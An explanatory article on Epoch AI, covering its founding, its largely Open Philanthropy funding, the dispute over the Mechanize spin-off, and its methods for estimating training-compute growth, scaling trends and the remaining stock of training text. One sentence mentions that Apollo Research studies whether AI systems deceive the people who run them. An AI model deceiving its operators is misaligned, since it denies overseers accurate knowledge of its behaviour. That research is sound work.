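# Epoch AI's trend research and the Mechanize spin-off

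## What Epoch AI is and what its measurements rest on

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that measures how fast the inputs to artificial intelligence grow: computing power, training data and better algorithms. In April 2025 three of its researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work. Epoch's largest funder had supported it under a programme on the risks of advanced AI. Some in the community worried about those risks called Mechanize a breach of trust, because people who had supplied the community's evidence were now working to speed up AI development.

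### From a dataset to an institute

Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* traces the institute's origin to 2021, when volunteers began gathering facts about machine learning models because they thought the field had too much hype and too little data. Jaime Sevilla, later the director, was then a doctoral student at the University of Aberdeen. His thesis work was on ways to explain the output of Bayesian networks, a kind of probability model, and had little to do with forecasting. According to his *cv*, he paused the doctorate in 2022. *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (Henshall, 2024) compares the situation the volunteers saw to a climate debate in which pundits and chief executives trade guesses and nobody has a climate model.

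Their first widely read paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues), came out early in 2022. It estimated the computation used to train each of 123 milestone systems, the oldest from the 1950s. Earlier datasets were about a third of that size. The paper found that training computation doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and roughly every six months afterwards. The group released the dataset publicly, and *The Economist*, the OECD and Our World in Data featured the work.

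The group founded Epoch in April 2022 and announced it publicly that June. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* lists seven founders: Sevilla, Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. Besiroglu, the associate director, had worked at MIT, the forecasting platform Metaculus and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He is the only one of the seven who went on to Mechanize. Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive the people who run them.

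Accounts differ on how many people left Epoch AI for Mechanize. In *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*, Dyos (2025) named three people, Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett, and reported that Barnett had already left while the other two planned to stay at Epoch for about another month. In June 2025, Sevilla wrote in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Besiroglu "and three other employees" had left to create the company.

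Rethink Priorities, a research charity, was Epoch's fiscal sponsor for its first years. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives a project's donations and handles its administration. Epoch later became a tax-exempt nonprofit under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, according to an earlier version of Epoch AI's *Our Funding*.

### How Epoch described its purpose

Whether Epoch AI was ever a safety organisation became one of the main points of dispute in 2025, so its early wording matters. At its launch, Epoch wrote that it "seeks to clarify when and how transformative AI capabilities will be developed", meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. It planned to collect data on past trends and build quantitative models that turn those trends into forecasts, with each line of work informing the other. The intended readers were grantmakers,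 policymakers and technical researchers making decisions about AI strategy. A footnote referred them to an essay by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research on why the speed of AI progress matters for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their makers intend.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2022*, a fundraising post from February 2023, came closer to stating a social goal. Epoch wanted to "enable better governance during this economic transition" by gathering information on the timing of new developments and studying which levers can influence AI progress. Thirteen people worked there by then, the equivalent of nine full-time staff.

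Neither post calls Epoch a safety organisation or takes a position on whether AI should arrive sooner or later. A reader who worried about catastrophe could still reasonably take "better governance" and "levers" to mean governance of the dangers and levers for slowing things down. Epoch made its position explicit only in June 2025, two months after Mechanize's launch, when Sevilla wrote that the staff disagreed on whether advancing AI would benefit society and that the organisation was "decidedly neutral on this question". He added that Epoch would take on projects that speed AI up or slow it down, provided that their main purpose was public understanding. His statement is good evidence of Epoch's policy since then, but much weaker evidence of what anyone understood in 2022.

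### The safety community and its money

Effective altruism is a movement, begun around 2010, whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out where money and careers do the most good. Many of its early projects concerned global poverty and farm animals. A large share of its members later came to rank a catastrophe caused by advanced AI among the most pressing problems, because people might misuse the technology or be unable to control it.

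The safety community partly overlaps with this movement. It consists of the researchers, funders and forum writers whose main concern is catastrophic risk from AI. It has no formal membership or agreed doctrine, and its members disagree about how large the danger is and whether slowing AI down would help. Much of its discussion takes place on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Epoch posted both its launch announcement and its 2023 request for money on the Effective Altruism Forum. People were already discussing the possible harm of such research when Epoch launched. In the comments on the forum copy of Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*, one participant argued for more openness but granted that Epoch had a duty to be "mindful of how their work could result in harm".

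The community's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the grantmaker called it plausible that systems able to outperform humans in nearly all intellectual work would arrive within a decade or two. It expected enormous benefits but thought severe harm was possible from misuse, accidents or drastic social change. Its AI programme supports work that could reduce these risks and improve preparedness, and Epoch's grants came from that programme.

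Open Philanthropy's connection to Epoch predates the institute. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged Open Philanthropy's funding of Sevilla in the 2022 paper, and Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker, advised the new institute. The table below takes dates and amounts from the current version of Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, which covers donations of $70,000 or more. The running totals are sums of those amounts.

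| Date | Amount | Purpose | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support | $1.96 million |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI | $2.15 million |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support | $9.07 million |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support over two years | $13.20 million |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark | $13.27 million |
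| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support | $21.77 million |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres | $24.51 million |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Compute budget | $25.11 million |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support | $47.85 million |

Open Philanthropy had granted Epoch $13.27 million by the end of March 2025, and it granted another $8.5 million in April, the month Mechanize was announced. A forum comment about the spin-off put the support at about $9 million, which is correct only for the first three grants. Epoch dates one of the grants to April 2024, but Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money, dates it to February 2025 in *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*. Both dates are before the launch, so the total does not change.

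"General support" means that the recipient decides how to spend the money, but Open Philanthropy still gave some reasons for funding Epoch. *Epoch — General Support (2022)* describes a group that investigates trends in machine learning and forecasts the development of transformative AI. For the 2023 grant, Open Philanthropy cited understanding the pace of progress and forecasting the economic effects of advanced AI. *Epoch AI Worldview Investigations* gives only the two-word label and the amount. Open Philanthropy filed each award under potential risks from advanced AI, but the purpose it stated was knowledge about AI's trajectory. In the later argument over whether Epoch had misled its donors, one side could cite the category and the other the stated purpose.

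In February 2023 Epoch AI asked donors for $6.07 million to cover October 2023 to September 2025, a period that extended past Mechanize's launch. Two months later it received somewhat more than that from Open Philanthropy alone.

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than 90%, by value, of the donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount. Other donors include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who funds much AI safety work ($600,000); Likith Govindaiah ($400,000); and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner ($200,000 for a pilot benchmark).

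Epoch also earns money from clients, including the companies whose progress it measures. It has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, for the British government and the EU AI Office, and for investment firms. OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, caused a separate dispute some months before Mechanize. Epoch AI says that it seeks full editorial control over what it publishes and charges at least as much as industry consultants, so that donations do not subsidise its clients. It keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, reasoning that they would gain value in the futures where its work matters most. An obvious objection is that these shares give a neutral observer a financial stake in the growth it measures.

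### Training, tokens and FLOP

Epoch's figures describe how neural networks are made. A neural network is a very large formula that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at what comes next. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions or more. The parameters start out random, so the first guesses are worthless.

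Training sets a model's parameters. For a language model, engineers first cut a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; in English a token averages about three-quarters of a word. The computer then runs a stretch of text through the network, compares the prediction for each next token with the actual token, and calculates what small change to each parameter would have improved the prediction. It makes those changes and moves on to the next stretch. The finished model's abilities come from this repeated correction, not from rules of grammar or facts about the world that someone wrote into the system.

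All of this is arithmetic, which makes it countable. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and training compute is the total number of such operations that went into a model. It measures an amount of work, whereas FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip. For the standard kind of language model the total follows from two numbers. Each token involves each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition when the network makes its guess, and working out the corrections costs about twice as much again. That is six operations per parameter per token:

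C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text thus takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need some 95 years for it; ten thousand such chips, working together without loss, would need three and a half days. The same relation lets an outsider estimate the compute of a model from its size and its data, or from the number of chips and the days they ran.

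### Scaling laws and the three inputs

Counting operations would be of little interest if they had no steady relation to results. The case that they do rests on scaling laws. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the error of each (how badly, on average, it predicts the next token), and fit a curve through the points. A common form is

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

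Here L is the error, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by having too little data. A, B, a and b are constants that come from the fit. The exponents are well below one, so returns diminish steeply. If a is 0.3, halving the second term takes about ten times as many parameters. But the error falls smoothly, so developers can use small, cheap models to estimate how a large one will do before they pay for it.

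The formula also shows why compute alone is not enough. If a developer enlarges the network but trains it on the same text, the second term shrinks while the third stays the same, so improvement eventually stalls. Using more compute well means raising N and D together, so the demand for text grows along with the demand for chips.

A scaling law predicts a model's error on the next token, but not whether the model can write a working program or plan an attack. How that error relates to such abilities has to be established empirically. Sevilla and colleagues were careful to call compute a "quantifiable proxy" for progress.

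The same paper names three fundamental factors behind progress in machine learning: compute, data and algorithms. Algorithmic progress covers every improvement in method that gets a better result from the same compute and data, such as a better network design or a better rule for adjusting the parameters. Researchers measure it by how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches last year's error with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. A developer who uses four times as many operations as before, with methods twice as efficient, has raised effective compute eightfold.

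Compute is the easiest of the three inputs for an outsider to measure, because the number of operations can often be worked out from published details. Working out how much usable text remains takes a chain of estimates, and algorithmic efficiency can be measured only by comparing models. Sevilla and colleagues therefore started with compute and left data for later work.

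## Measuring the growth of training compute

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. To calculate this rate, Epoch's staff choose which models to count, estimate the compute used to train each one, often without help from its developer, and fit a line through the estimates. Their choices can change the result considerably.

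### Which models count

The database began with the 123 systems in the 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues and now holds over 3,700, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. An automated web search looks for new models every week, and staff add others by hand. Under Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, reliable documents must show that a model exists, the model must learn, and someone must have trained it. A theoretical proposal for a learning machine does not qualify, even if it was influential.

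Many of the trend lines use only "notable" models. A model can qualify with more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result on a recognised test or comparable historical importance. It can also qualify if its training cost reached $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff may also add models at their discretion. Epoch AI defines frontier models, a narrower group, as those in the top ten by training compute when they came out.

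Selecting notable models can bias the trend. Models included because they were expensive to train tend to use a lot of compute, and the training cost required for inclusion rises with that of the most expensive model. The citation threshold has a similar effect, since a small model released last year has had no time to collect 5,000 citations. Both effects should make the trend steeper than it would be across all models. But Sevilla and colleagues expected a wider sample to make the recent trend steeper still, because the largest models in their data were growing more slowly than the rest. The net direction of the bias is therefore unclear. They also warned that their sample favoured academic publications and work in English, and that they chose models from 2020 onwards subjectively. Their citation threshold was 1,000 rather than 5,000, so "notable" covered a somewhat different set of models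 in 2022 than it does today.

The frontier definition avoids much of this problem because a top-ten list needs only the ten largest models, so missing small ones doesn't affect it. But outsiders must be able to tell how large those ten are.

### Estimating the compute of one model

When a developer reports its training compute, Epoch's staff copy the number. When it does not, they prefer to count operations, using the relation C ≈ 6ND. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens:

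6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

If a developer trains on the same text several times, D in the formula must count every pass. In a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only part of the network, N must count only the parameters that are active for each token. If the developer publishes only the total parameter count, outsiders have to guess the active count.

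The other method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical top speed that the chips reach in practice. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about a hundred times the compute of GPT-3. Chips fall short of their peak performance because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% of peak as typical for large training runs, and the cases in Epoch's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* range more widely, from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Epoch prefers counting operations mainly because it otherwise has to guess this percentage.

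Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model, relies on two assumptions. OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 V100-days of training, where a V100-day is one day of work by one Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and 30% utilisation, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The number format matters because chips work faster on less precise numbers. The researchers who trained MedBERT, a medical language model, used one V100 for a week but did not report the format, and the choice of format alone could change the estimate fourfold.

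If neither a model's size nor its hardware is public, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from its test scores. For each test, staff fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute they know, then read off the compute that would match the unknown model's score. This method overestimates the compute of unusually efficient models. It also assumes that more compute brings better scores, so Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of any study of that relationship.

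Epoch AI labels the uncertainty of each record's compute estimate and treats the label as a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. GPT-4's estimate is labeled "Speculative" because it depends on second-hand reports about the model's hardware and training time. The central estimate is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the interval runs from about 6 × 10²³, twice GPT-3's compute, to about 6 × 10²⁶, more than the largest training run that Epoch lists.

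### Fitting the trend

The systems in the 2022 paper span about twenty orders of magnitude, so a plot of raw compute would show only the last few. Epoch fits its line to the logarithm of compute instead. If compute multiplies by a constant factor g each year, the logarithm rises in a straight line:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t, with g = 10^b

Here t is the publication date in years, and a regression finds the a and b that best match the data. The doubling time in months follows from the growth factor:

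T = 12 × log 2 / log g

If training compute grows 4.5x a year, its doubling time is 12 × 0.301 / 0.653, or about 5.5 months. It is 6 months at 4x a year and 5.2 months at 5x.

Sevilla and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of the slope. They drew 1,000 random samples from their dataset, multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between one half and two, refitted the line each time, and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the slopes. This accounts for chance in which models got into the dataset and for independent errors in the estimates, but not for an error that many estimates share. If outsiders consistently overestimate the compute of secretive companies, all 1,000 lines will be too steep at the recent end. The factor of two also looks narrow compared with the factor of 31 that Epoch now allows for a speculative record.

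### From three eras to fivefold growth

The table compares the 2022 results with Epoch AI's 2024 revision and its latest figure. The ranges are 95% intervals for the 2022 results and 90% intervals for the later figures. Where a source gives only a growth factor or only a doubling time, the other is calculated from it.

| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
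| Sevilla and colleagues | All (19) | 1952–2010 | 1.5x | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale (72) | 2010–2022 | 4.3x | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale (16) | 2015–2022 | 2.3x | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable | 2010–2024 | 4.1x (3.7–4.6) | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Frontier | 2010–2024 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 months |
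| Epoch AI, 2024 | Frontier, without two outliers | 2018–2024 | 4.2x (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, latest | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5x (4–6) | 5.2 months |

Earlier researchers had reached very different estimates from small samples. Sevilla and colleagues recount that an OpenAI analysis of 15 systems found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while a later review concluded that growth between 2018 and 2020 had slowed to a doubling time of more than two years. Sevilla and colleagues thought both analyses had mixed two groups of models. In their account, companies began training a separate class of very large models in late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. The compute used to train these models started about a hundred times above the main trend and then grew more slowly.

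That third era has not held up well. It rested on 16 models, which the researchers picked by eye before choosing a statistical threshold to match, and they said the slower growth might be noise. Extending that growth from GPT-3 gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch's central estimate for GPT-4 is six times that.

For the 2024 revision, Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates and replaced the large-scale class with the simpler top-ten rule. The overall trend for notable models had barely changed. At the frontier, growth had slowed around 2018, though how much depends on whether AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are counted. They used so much compute for their time that including them cuts the later growth rate from 4.2x to 3.3x a year. Epoch AI left them out on the grounds that most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training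 data, which was unusual then. It recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary and as the baseline for forecasts.

As a check, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 at a growth rate of 4x a year. This gave 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's release date and 4 × 10²⁵ for that of Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023, compared with estimates of 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ for the models themselves. The match is weaker evidence than it appears because the 4x rate was partly derived from the same models. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found rates between roughly 3x and 7x, depending on which models it counted. Over the three and a half years to Gemini Ultra, the highest rate gives about twenty times as much compute as the lowest, so the data support rapid exponential growth much more firmly than any one rate.

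### Cost, hardware and power

Training compute has grown through much higher spending as well as more compute per dollar. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which Besiroglu co-wrote, estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. This is amortised cost, which counts hardware only for the part of its useful life that a training run uses. For models such as GPT-4, chips and staff were the largest expenses, at tens of millions of dollars each, while energy was only 2–6% of the total. If that trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The estimate replaced an earlier one of about 3.1x a year, based on 124 systems, from Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*.

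AI supercomputers have grown more slowly than training runs. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gathered data on 500 systems built between 2019 and 2025. Performance doubled every nine months, or about 2.5x a year, while hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. If this continues, the leading machine of 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. Companies own a growing share of this capacity, while the share owned by governments and universities has shrunk.

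Training compute grew nearly twice as fast as the supercomputers partly because developers ran them for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth since 2020, then estimated at 4.8x a year, to longer runs. This source of growth will run out, because a developer that trains one model for much more than a year risks finishing with outdated chips and methods. Without it, training compute would grow by about 2.8x a year, close to the rate for the supercomputers.

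Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the compute for that model "was not available as part of one cluster".

### Whether the growth can last until 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined four constraints that could stop training compute from growing 4x a year: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and latency. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. As The Decoder noted, that is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

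Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips next. Energy is a small part of the cost of training, but power plants and transmission lines take years to build, and spending more can't shorten that time much. The limit on data depends on how much usable text exists, which is estimated separately.

Latency also limits the size of a training run. Each training step depends on the result of the previous one. Within a step, signals must pass through every layer of the network and between chips, which takes time no matter how many chips the developer has. Processing more text per step reduces the number of steps, but only up to a point. Epoch AI estimated that these delays would limit a run on current designs to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, so they should not constrain training before 2030.

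The evidence so far neither refutes the forecast nor strongly confirms it. At 4x growth a year from GPT-4, training compute would reach about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, which matches Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, released by xAI that July. The same growth rate gives nearly 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026, but Epoch lists no training run of that size. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would require growth of just under 3x a year from Grok 4, so the forecast allows for some slowing.

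Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that the capacity of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. The largest known data centre has a power capacity of roughly 1 GW, about a ninth of what Pilz and colleagues project for 2030. At 40% utilisation, their projected machine would need about 290 days for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The two forecasts are therefore consistent only if a developer uses the world's best machine to train a single model for most of a year, or combines several sites.

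Chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute has, so a developer that wants to stay on the old trend must use a larger share of the world's chips. There is some room for this, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used just 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. The developer must also spend more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

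In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again judged continued growth feasible. It named a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research as the most likely reasons for a departure from the trend. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues instead that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that progress on the scale of the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. Both expect fast growth for another year or two, so current data cannot show which is right.

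### GPT-5 and the trouble with "training compute"

Until 2025, each numbered GPT model had used around 100 times the compute of the one before. If that pattern had held, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out earlier the same year.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to a change in how developers train models. Pre-training is the long phase in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes the model for use, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Most language models had received about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. From around September 2024, developers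 of "reasoning models", which work through a problem in writing before they answer, found ways to make extra post-training worthwhile.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving, in round numbers, with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same post-training spending could give equal performance with only $20 million of pre-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and the saving varies with the test.

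The saving alone does not explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 and get an even better model. Epoch AI attributes this to a lack of time. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments and more compute for each one. It also takes more RL environments (simulated tasks with automatic graders), which take time to build. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. This explanation is plausible, but it is an outside inference, and OpenAI published neither model's compute.

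Epoch AI's figures cover the final training run but not the experiments that lead up to it. Epoch AI estimates from press projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including both final runs and experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run used less.

The same analysis casts doubt on using the largest training runs as a guide to the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute of the largest runs kept growing about 5x a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform its rivals.

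Compute for reinforcement learning is also harder to count than compute for pre-training. The 6ND formula assumes that a model processes each token once and learns from it. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes out many attempts, at roughly 2 operations per parameter per token, and may then learn from only some of them. Outsiders rarely know how many attempts the developer generated. The database also records fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, in a separate column from the main total. This separation mattered little while post-training was 1% of the compute. According to one estimate in Epoch AI's analysis, post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would match pre-training within eight months.

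AlphaGo raised the same difficulty years earlier because it spent most of its compute generating its own training data, but Epoch AI could set it aside as an exception. That will no longer work if frontier language models come to do the same. Developers may also use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

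Training compute also excludes inference, the compute used to run a finished model. A reasoning model's results depend partly on how long it runs for each answer, so two models with equal training compute can perform very differently. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and inference each account for about a third of AI's power demand.

Secrecy makes all of these problems worse. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* urged researchers to disclose their figures routinely, but the estimates for the most important models still depend on leaks, test scores and guesses about hardware. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because the easy gains from post-training would soon run out and OpenAI was adding chips. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra a year later. Epoch AI's list of key findings has no compute figure for it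 or any other 2026 model, and still shows Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

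## Estimating how much training data is left

Training with more compute also requires more text, so Epoch AI's compute forecasts depend partly on how much text exists. Its researchers have estimated this twice. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised the paper under the same title and moved the median date to 2028. Besiroglu co-wrote both versions. Each time, the researchers estimated the data stock (the amount of human-written text usable for training), projected the growth of training datasets, and estimated when the datasets would match the stock in size.

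### From web pages to usable tokens

The 2024 estimate starts with the number of pages in Google's index, the set of pages the search engine can return. Google doesn't publish this number, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred it from word frequencies. They measured how often 100 words, from common to rare, occur in RefinedWeb, a large cleaned collection of web pages, then recorded how many results Google reports for each word. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

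Some of the uncertainty comes from Google's result counts. The researchers used the ones Google supplies to programmers, which are about twice as high as those on its website. The estimate also depends on how much of the web is in English. The share is about 45% of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, but another estimate for the whole web is 20%. If the lower figure is right, the index could be 2.25 times as large.

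Epoch AI then converts pages into tokens, at a little over four characters of web text per token. It estimates the total at around 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates, or roughly 2,000 per page.

Developers would not want to train on all of this text. The makers of FineWeb, a filtered web dataset, threw away about 85% of the tokens they started with. On the other hand, developers can use good text more than once. Each full pass through a dataset is called an epoch, and experiments in 2023 found that a model can train for several epochs without learning much less from each one. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that repetition makes the stock two to five times as large in effect. For illustration, if filtering keeps 20% of the 500 trillion tokens and repetition is worth a factor of three, the effective stock is

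500 trillion × 0.2 × 3 = 300 trillion tokens

This matches their central estimate, which has a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The stock also changes slowly over time. Google's index has fluctuated around a stable size for a decade, which surprised the researchers because the number of internet users kept rising. Perhaps pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear, or Google limits its index. The researchers therefore also modelled how much text people produce, using world population and the share of people online. They expect an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens by 2028.

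### When datasets catch up with the stock

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways. One projection extends the past growth of training datasets. The other starts from expected compute and assumes compute-optimal training, the balance of model size and data that gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute. For standard language models, this takes about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 into C ≈ 6ND gives

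D = √(20 × C / 6)

The dataset grows with the square root of compute, so a developer who quadruples compute needs twice as much text. The researchers weighted the two projections equally and got a median of 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. A compute-optimal training run that used the whole stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

A simpler formula, which treats the stock as fixed, shows what drives the date:

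t = ln(S/D) / ln(g)

Here t is the number of years left, S the stock, D the largest current dataset and g the yearly growth factor. In spring 2024, the largest known dataset was the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3. With a stock of 300 trillion and growth of 2.5x a year,

t = ln(300/15) / ln(2.5) = 3.00 / 0.92 ≈ 3.3 years

which gives a date in mid-2027. If datasets only double each year, as they would with compute growing fourfold, the answer is 4.3 years, or 2028. The size of the stock matters less than one might expect. With growth at 2.5x, a stock of 100 trillion tokens would last 2.1 years and a stock of 1,000 trillion would last 4.6, so a tenfold difference in the stock moves the date by only two and a half years.

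Developers can also reach the limit sooner if they overtrain their models, which means using more data than is compute-optimal. They overtrain because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of five means using five times as many tokens per parameter as is compute-optimal. For the same compute, the model has √5, or about 2.2, times as much training text and proportionally fewer parameters. If 15 trillion tokens is the compute-optimal amount in the example above, the developer needs 34 trillion, and the time left falls from 3.3 years to 2.4. If the developer overtrains by a factor of 100, it needs 150 trillion tokens, and the stock lasts nine months.

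The researchers' fuller model gives similar results, with dates of 2027 for 5x overtraining and 2025 for 100x. They calculated that overtraining by as much as 100x could maximise profits, depending on how demand responds to better models. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by about 10x and the 8-billion-parameter version by nearly 100x. The largest models tend to be less overtrained because the extra data costs more to process at that scale.

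### Why the forecast moved, and how it has done

The table gives the main estimates from both versions. All intervals are 90%, except the 80% interval for the exhaustion date in the 2024 version.

| Version | Text counted | Stock | Median year of exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | High-quality text | 9 trillion words (4.6–17 trillion) | 2024 (2023–2025) |
| 2022 | All text, including low-quality | 740 trillion words (69 trillion–71 quadrillion) | 2032 (2028–2039) from past growth, 2040 (2034–2048) from compute |
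| 2024 | Public text, adjusted for quality and repetition | 300 trillion tokens (100–1,000 trillion) | 2028 (2026–2032) |

In 2022 the researchers judged quality by what developers were then using. They assumed a good dataset was a roughly even mix of web text and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, so the supply of curated text limited the total. Later experiments found that carefully filtered web text can produce better models than curated collections. This raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold, and the finding on repeated use raised it another two to five times. Together they account for most of the increase from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. If datasets grow 2.5x a year, thirty times as much data lasts 3.7 years longer, close to the four years by which the median date moved.

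The first forecast correctly predicted how fast datasets would grow but underestimated the supply of text. At the researchers' rate of 0.8 words per token, Llama 3's dataset comes to about 12 trillion words, more than the central estimate of all high-quality text in 2022. Datasets thus reached that estimate in 2024, as predicted, but developers kept finding more text to train on.

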